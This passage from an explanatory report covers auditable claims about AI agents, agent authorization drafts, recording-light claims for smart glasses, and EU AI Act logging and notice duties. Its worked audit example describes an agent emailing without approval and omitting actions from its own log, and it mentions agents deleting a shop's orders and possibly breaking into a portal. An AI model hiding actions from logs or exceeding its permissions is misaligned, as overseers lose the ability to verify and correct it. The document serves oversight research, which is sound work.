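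"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" cautions that the mechanisms it proposes are unlikely to be enough. It notes that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones that matter most to the public, and that a claim may be verifiable without anyone verifying it. People harmed by an AI system may also lack the power to force a change even after a claim is shown to be false.

### Judging a single action

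An audit trail is useful only if it contains what the auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, worked out what that is for one action by an agent. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it shouldn't have. They argue that an auditor needs five things:

- A record of the action, with enough detail to reconstruct it.
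- Its context, including failed attempts, retries and approvals.
- Enough information to decide whether the action complied with a stated policy.
- The chain of people, agents and tools responsible for it.
- Protection of the record against later changes.

The steps that led an AI agent to send an email can change how an auditor sees it. The agent may have tried to send a different version, triggered a safety check, reworded the message and then obtained a person's approval. A log containing only the final email would omit these earlier steps.

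Nian and colleagues also prove that if a policy depends on a field that the log never stores, the log cannot show whether anyone complied, however many entries it has. For example, if a rule requires a person to approve each payment, a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether the agent followed it. The answer is then "undecidable", which is different from finding that the agent complied or that it broke the rule.

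Recording the necessary details doesn't have to slow an agent down much. The paper cites a program called Aegis that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. In tests, it stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The framework has a weakness that its authors acknowledge. Their measure of context cannot distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Their integrity scale also gives its top grade to signed logs, which can still have missing entries. Zhao, a co-author, returned to the problem in the later paper.

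### When a claim is auditable

Zhao and colleagues extend the framework from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "every action is logged". They call a claim auditable when whoever makes it has specified four things:

1. The policy that the actions must meet, including its version.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them.
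4. The rule for reaching a verdict.

All four must be set before anyone judges the claim. Otherwise, a company that had already seen the records could choose a period that leaves out a bad week. The idea comes from accountants, who confirm that suitable criteria exist and evidence is obtainable before they agree to examine a company's statement. "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it gives no criteria for judging safety.

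A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records establish that any action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported only if the records show that each such action complied and there is evidence that they captured every one. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to say which record is missing.

### "A person approves every external email"

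The researchers illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". This claim doesn't specify what counts as approval, which emails and months it covers, or where an auditor could check.

The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of policy P-7 requires each of these emails to have a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate program called an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. The auditor will use three logs: the agent's own, the authorization server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway, through which all outgoing email passes.

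This claim is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, although their text could be just as confidential, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A firm that passed the audit would have to avoid advertising the result as proof of the original statement.

Suppose the auditor starts with only the agent's settings. They include an approval step but let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The settings do not show what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine from them whether the claim is true.

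She then gets all three logs for an email labelled tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant. The server recorded that a user named Alvarez approved this grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. This email complied, but she still has to match every other delivery in March.

The next email, tx-23, went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under Alvarez's account, but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant for this email, and it contains none. The email therefore broke the policy, which contradicts the claim about March whatever the remaining records contain.

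The agent's log again lists no grant for tx-31. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, and that log may have contained one, so the auditor cannot report a violation. She reports the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Finally, she checks the agent's log as a whole. It is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every test. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The fourth email is another violation if the agent sent it, but a person may have used the same account, and the claim covers only what the agent sent. Whether the email violates the claim is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

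The verdict on tx-23 depends on the facts that the agent sent the email and that no grant for it existed. The auditor cannot rule out a grant for tx-31, and she cannot show that the agent sent the extra email. Even for tx-23, the records do not show whether Alvarez understood or intended what the chat window recorded.

### Why some records can never support a claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that certain kinds of evidence cannot support such a claim, however carefully somebody examines them. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

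- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

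A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Take two possible histories of March, w₁ and w₂, that leave exactly the same records, and suppose the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂. If R stands for the records and V for the verdict, then:

R(w₁) = R(w₂), so V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂))

The rule uses only the records, which are the same in both histories, so it must return the same verdict for both. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

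For example, in w₁ the agent sends two emails, both with grants. In w₂ it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves that email out of its log. An auditor who reads only the log sees the same two entries in both cases.

Checking an agent's claim that it sent no forbidden emails requires an independent record that would show one. If the agent could send a forbidden email without changing any independent record, the same records would fit both a true claim and a false one, so no sound rule could return "supported". The gateway's log can provide this record if every external email has to pass through the gateway.

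The same argument shows why an approval has to be tied to the exact action. If the independent records do not show that a person approved a particular email, with its recipient and attachment, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it. The confirmation in the chat window does not prove approval, because the agent's own software wrote it. A grant that said only "may send email" would not be enough either, because it would look the same whoever the recipient was.

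A person can approve a defined batch of emails instead of each one separately, and that approval is still checkable. Zhao and colleagues warn that constant requests for approval may encourage people to trust the system too readily.

Their last condition is that integrity cannot substitute for completeness. Omitting an email doesn't change the entries that the audited party did submit, so w₁ and w₂ still look the same even if those entries are signed and hash-chained and an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash.

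Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. One email and a complete log of grants were enough to contradict the firm's claim, but supporting it would require evidence about every email the agent could have sent.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action may not hold. Dai and colleagues rigged a harness to add text that the model had never produced, and a dishonest firm could rig its own to add actions. Allowing for invented actions does not make a log without an independent counterpart any easier to verify, because it adds possible histories behind the same records and the twins in the proofs are still among them. But it weakens verdicts of "contradicted". For tx-23, the evidence that the agent had sent the email was the agent's own entry. A firm has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, but a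 faulty harness or an intruder could add one, so an auditor should look for other evidence of the sender.

Logs written by independent systems can also be wrong. Microsoft's Copilot logs were outside its customers' control and still lacked entries. If the mail gateway failed to record some deliveries, the firm's false claim could seem supported. If the authorization server failed to record a grant, a properly approved email would look like a violation. So the auditor has to test the independent logs against known actions too, as Datadog did with Microsoft's.

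In the worked example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server. A client who distrusts the whole firm couldn't treat any of the three logs as independent and would need an outside record, such as the log of a mail server that received the emails.

Approvals raise a similar problem. If Alvarez leaves a laptop unlocked and a colleague clicks "approve", the server will record that Alvarez approved.

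The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a complete gateway log would not support the claim if the agent could also send documents through a messaging app. The method also cannot verify compliance with policies that depend on meaning, such as a rule against disclosing identifying information, because no field in a log reliably shows whether a paragraph identifies someone.

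The verdicts could also reward poor record-keeping. If tx-31 did break the policy, the firm avoided a finding of a violation because the server's log was lost. The researchers propose reporting the loss separately, but they leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show what happened. A customer could settle this in advance, for example with a contract that penalizes missing records. The auditor could then report that she does not know what happened, and the firm would still have a reason to keep its logs.

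Nobody has yet shown how well the method works in practice. Zhao and colleagues invented the firm's records as a teaching example and did not run an agent. They suggest a test in which researchers plant known violations among complete records, delete some of the evidence, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Such a test could also show how often real claims are undecidable. If nearly all were, companies might have little incentive to submit to the method, though customers would learn which records to ask for.

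### The IETF draft on agent identity

The grants in the example follow a real proposal. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which uses existing internet standards to give agents identities and permissions. Its authors work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal, and the IETF's page for the draft shows that a working-group version had replaced it by September 2026. The proposal therefore has more standing than an individual draft, but it is still work in progress and creates no legal duty.

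The July version deals directly with the problem of tx-23. It states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be linked to a grant from the authorization server. It also requires tamper-evident logs and sets out what they must contain at a minimum:

- The agent's identity.
- The user or system it acts for, if there is one.
- The tool or resource it wants to use.
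- The action it requests and the decision on that request.
- The time and a reference number.
- Any assessment of risk that influenced the decision.
- Any later withdrawal of permission or other corrective step, and the reason.

A log with only these fields could show that the agent asked to send an email for Alvarez and that the server allowed it. It would not have to include the recipient or the attachment, so it could not show whether the email complied with P-7. The draft also leaves each organisation to set its own policy and criteria for judging compliance. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding the exact details of each action to the minimum fields, and naming a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences.

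Two other drafts are meant to fill some of these gaps. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact request an agent sent after receiving permission. The record could show which recipient and attachment the request contained, but an action that bypassed the authorization system would leave no such record. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) would link agents' audit records to attestations and to receipts from transparency logs.

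### A checkable claim about a recording light

The same requirements apply to claims about sensing. Suppose a maker of smart glasses says that "the light is on whenever the camera records". The maker could turn this into a claim that a laboratory can check:

| Requirement | A possible entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | The light comes on within a tenth of a second of the image sensor starting and stays on until it stops, whether or not the glasses save the pictures; software version 4.2 |
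| Actions and period | Every use of the camera on 50 unaltered pairs during tests from 1 to 31 October |
| Records and writers | The laboratory's measurements of the sensor and the light; the glasses' own log of camera use, written by the maker's software |
| Decision rule | One use without the light contradicts the claim; support requires complete measurements of every use, with the light on each time; otherwise the claim is undecidable |

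The first entry above must define "records". If the word covered only what the wearer saves, as in Meta's description of its light, the claim would still be true of glasses that analysed a room all day with the light off. The entry therefore ties the light to the sensor.

The scope of the claim matters just as much. If the claim covered altered glasses, it would already be false, because a hobbyist has disabled the light on some pairs for a fee. Limiting the claim to unaltered glasses is fair to the maker, but the maker should state that limit wherever it advertises the result.

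The glasses' log may show that the software sent a command to turn on the light, but not that the light came on. The laboratory therefore needs to measure the light itself and to detect, without relying on the glasses' software, when the sensor is running.

No comparable record exists for all the glasses in public use. Someone could record with the light off without changing any independent record, so logs alone could never support the claim for all of them. The claim would be easier to contradict, because a bystander's video might show a pair with its light off for a full minute when the wearer's own saved video shows it was recording. An investigator would still have to match the times, identify the glasses and, if the claim covered only unaltered pairs, show that nobody had tampered with them.

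Zhao and colleagues require evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. A hardware interlock could provide it without an independent log. If the camera can receive power only when current is flowing through the light, an engineer who examines the circuit has good reason to believe the claim for every unaltered pair of glasses of that design. MacBook owners once wrongly believed something similar about their cameras, so the maker would have to name the circuit and the people who examined it. Even then, a bystander would not know whether a particular pair had been altered.

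## Legal duties to keep logs and to tell people they are being sensed

An auditor can test a claim about an AI system only if somebody kept records, and a company that expects its records to look bad has little reason to keep them unless the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make logging compulsory for the systems it classes as high-risk. Since August 2026 it has required some operators to tell people that an AI system is analysing their faces, voices or bodies.

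The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing who is eligible for public benefits, and identifying people at a distance by their faces. The second is for systems that keep products such as medical devices and lifts safe. These systems are high-risk if the product is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I and has to pass an outside safety assessment before sale.

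### What a system has to record

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is its operator.

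For most systems, Article 12 requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One logs every application, score and software version, while the other logs only errors, updates and unusual patterns in the scores. Both could argue that they comply, but only the first log would help an applicant find out why she was ranked last.

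The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces, for example, with a database. The log must contain at least:

- The date and time when each use of the system started and ended.
- The database that the system searched.
- The input, such as a picture of a face, that led to a match.
- The people who checked the result.

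Suppose cameras at a railway station wrongly match a traveller's face with a photograph of a wanted man. An investigator could use the log to find the picture, the database it was checked against, and the names of the staff who confirmed the match, and then ask them why they accepted it. The Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The required fields leave out everyone whose face did not match. If the system scanned 40,000 travellers that day, a minimal log would show only when it was running and the few matches it made. This avoids recording the other travellers' journeys, but nobody could work out from the log how often the system wrongly matches the people it scans, or whether it missed someone it should have recognised. A count of the faces scanned would help in estimating the rate of wrong matches without identifying anyone, but Article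 12 does not require one.

### How long companies must keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for operators. Other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period.

Six months would be long enough for some of the disputes described earlier but not others. A six-month log would still have existed when Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach, nearly three months after it happened. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon began asking Tesla for its crash data four years after she died.

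Providers and operators have to keep logs only if the logs are under their control. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, an employer that uses it to rank job applicants may have no logs to keep.

An amendment passed in July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex) lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to keep any data needed to judge whether it complied with the Act. The office can also inspect premises, copy records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. An order to keep data cannot recover anything deleted before the office learned of a problem.

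### When the duties start and which systems they miss

None of these logging duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they were to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Its opening paragraphs cite difficulties caused partly by late technical standards and partly by delays in setting up national authorities.

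Systems that are on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that buys software for ranking applicants in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without an Article 12 log. AI companies update their products often, so how many systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Providers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

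The Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked, also has permanent limits:

- **Ordinary agents and assistants.** A coding agent or an office assistant is not high-risk merely because it can delete files or read confidential ones. It could become high-risk if a company adapted it to rank job applicants.
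- **Research and testing before sale.** The Act generally does not cover this work, although tests in real-world conditions are a separate matter.
- **Private use.** People who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as operators.
- **Military and national security use.** Systems used only for these purposes are outside the Act.
- **Products with their own rules.** The logging articles do not apply directly to cars, which have separate recording rules, or to aircraft. The amendment added machinery to this group, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, including one on keeping logs.

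The Act exempts some systems released under an open-source licence, but not high-risk ones. The amendment clarifies that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Most of the agents described in earlier sections would probably not need an Article 12 log. The Act selects systems mainly by their intended use, so it can miss an agent that does serious damage during a task nobody considered sensitive. The software firm's agent that deleted an online shop's orders was doing ordinary programming work. OpenAI's agent was used internally to research medical spending, so the logging duty probably would not have covered it even if it had broken into a European portal.

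### Who can change the log and who can see it

Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log, so a provider could plausibly comply by writing events to an ordinary file that the operator can change. Another article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work, but that does not cover an operator that edits its own log.

There is also no general duty to keep an independent record. The provider and the operator may both have logs, but the same software would have written them, so an event missing from one would probably be missing from the other. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* criticizes Article 12 for not identifying the records that would settle a particular claim.

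The rules for police come closer to creating an independent record. When police use a high-risk system to search existing footage for a particular suspect, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours afterwards. The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. An overseer could compare these requests with the system's log and ask about any search without a matching request. Some unmatched searches would be lawful, because police do not need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The comparison would not reveal a search that police neither logged nor requested authorisation for.

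Public authorities can ask a provider for the logs it controls, but the Act does not give an affected person a right to the whole log. A rejected job applicant can complain to the authority that supervises the system, and if the decision significantly affects her, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. She can also use data protection law to request the personal data the employer holds about her, which may include parts of the log. She may still have to rely on the authority to compare the employer's explanation with the whole log.

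### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could settle some of these questions, but the two on logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still unfinished in September 2026. The European standard matters more for the Act because a company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

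A standard could specify which events each type of system should log and how to protect the entries. Companies could still show compliance in another way, so even a strict standard might not make every log tamper-evident. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which could make it harder for companies to comply by keeping only a minimal log.

In 2026 an international group of researchers, AI companies and government institutes included auditability among ten voluntary principles for managing the risks of AI agents. A customer could put this principle into a contract, but it creates no legal duty by itself.

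### Telling people that a system is sensing them

The duties to inform people are further along and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Only the duty to mark AI-generated content had a grace period, which ended on 2 December for systems already on the market.

One part of Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty covers two-way exchanges, not systems that only collect data, so it does little for bystanders. It also excludes communication between machines, so it would not require an agent to announce itself to a government web portal.

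The part about sensing covers two kinds of system. Emotion recognition infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. Biometric categorisation uses such data to sort people into groups, for example by age or gender. Operators of either must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. Other articles will add notices about high-risk systems:

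| What people must learn | Who must tell them | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| That they are interacting with an AI system | Provider, through the system's design | 2 August 2026 |
| That a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Operator | 2 August 2026 |
| That their employer will use a high-risk system at their workplace | Employer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
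| That a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them | Operator | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

In July, the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines that explain how operators must notify people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The notice must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and given no later than a person's first exposure to the system. Operators can choose its form. For example, they can put a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors into age groups, or show a message before a computer game starts recording the player's face to capture emotions.

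The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the operator is using the system, though data protection law may. Operators do not have to give notice when the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful. For example, the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, even if people are notified.

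A visitor can read a sign at the entrance before she comes into the cameras' view, which is an advantage over a recording light. But the sign doesn't show whether the system is running, and she can't check whether it describes the system correctly. If the gallery puts up no sign, she will probably assume it has no such system. National authorities enforce most of these rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they first have to find out that the system exists.

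The duty also covers systems that analyse recordings later, where it may be hard to carry out. If a shop decides in March to use old footage to sort January's customers by age, it will have no easy way to inform them.

### Why the café customer gets no notice

The law firm Stephenson Harwood cites a wearable that infers mood as an example of a system covered by the notice rule. If a shop gave its staff smart glasses that read customers' moods, it would have to tell the customers. But someone who wears the same glasses in a café for his own purposes has no duty under the AI Act to tell the people whose moods he reads. The maker of the glasses has no duty under this rule either, because the rule applies to operators.

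Under the European Commission's explanation of the Act, a wearer who regularly earns money from his videos may count as a professional, which could include some of the men who film themselves approaching women. They would have to give this notice only if they used an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system, and filming alone does not count as either. Glasses that display a stranger's name would not necessarily require the notice, because identifying a person is different from putting her in a category. Other laws, including privacy and harassment laws, may still restrict what these wearers do.

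Article 50 does not require a recording light or forbid owners to disable one. In September 2021, soon after the first Ray-Ban Stories smart glasses went on sale, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether the glasses' recording light gave people effective notice. They said that Facebook (now Meta) had not shown them comprehensive field testing of this, and asked the company to demonstrate that the light was effective and to run a public information campaign.

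The authorities were right to ask for a demonstration, because requiring a light on every pair of glasses could achieve little if most people don't see it or don't know what it means. A more useful law would require that a minimum share of bystanders notice and understand the signal in an independent test. It would also have to specify whether the signal covers sensing without saved footage, and ban disabling the signal or selling a service that does so.

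### A full log is also a privacy risk

The people these laws are meant to protect may also have reasons to object to detailed logs. The log at the railway station contains the faces of people the system matched, including those it matched by mistake. A full log of job applications could contain thousands of people's work histories, and perhaps details of their health or family. A thief or a curious employee could misuse either log, and the operator might later use the data for another purpose.

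The Act deals with this partly by letting data protection law shorten the six-month period. EU data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Complying with the AI Act counts as such a purpose, but it does not justify copying everything a system senses. Similarly, the Commission says the marks on AI-generated content should show that AI produced the content but not identify the person who created it.

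If a court refuses to authorise a police search, police must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to it. This protects the person they were looking for, but it may also destroy the best evidence of what the police did. The Act reduces this problem by requiring police to document each use in the case file and to show that documentation, apart from sensitive operational data, to supervisory authorities on request. An overseer could then learn that the search took place, even if the pictures had been deleted.

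Operators could apply the same idea more widely by storing the record of an event separately from its content, as the Agent Flight Recorder does. The employer could keep the time, software version and result of each ranking for several years, and delete the applications much sooner. An auditor could still count how many people the system rejected and see when the software changed. But once the employer had deleted an application, the auditor could not test whether the system had treated that applicant fairly.

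The case for keeping the content until people have had a reasonable chance to object seems strong for decisions about jobs, benefits or arrests, because people cannot properly challenge a decision without the information behind it. The case is much weaker for cameras that scan everyone who passes. Most of those people will never have a dispute with the operator, and a full log would turn a momentary scan into a lasting record of where they were. For these cameras, the Act's rule requiring data only for matches is sensible, provided that someone independent also tests how often the system makes mistakes.

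A person can sometimes stop an operator from deleting her data. Under EU data protection law, she can ask it to keep personal data that she needs for a legal claim, even if the operator no longer needs them. The operator can then delete most people's data on schedule and keep only what is relevant to a dispute. But she has to ask before the data are deleted, so she needs to find out in time that an AI system was involved.
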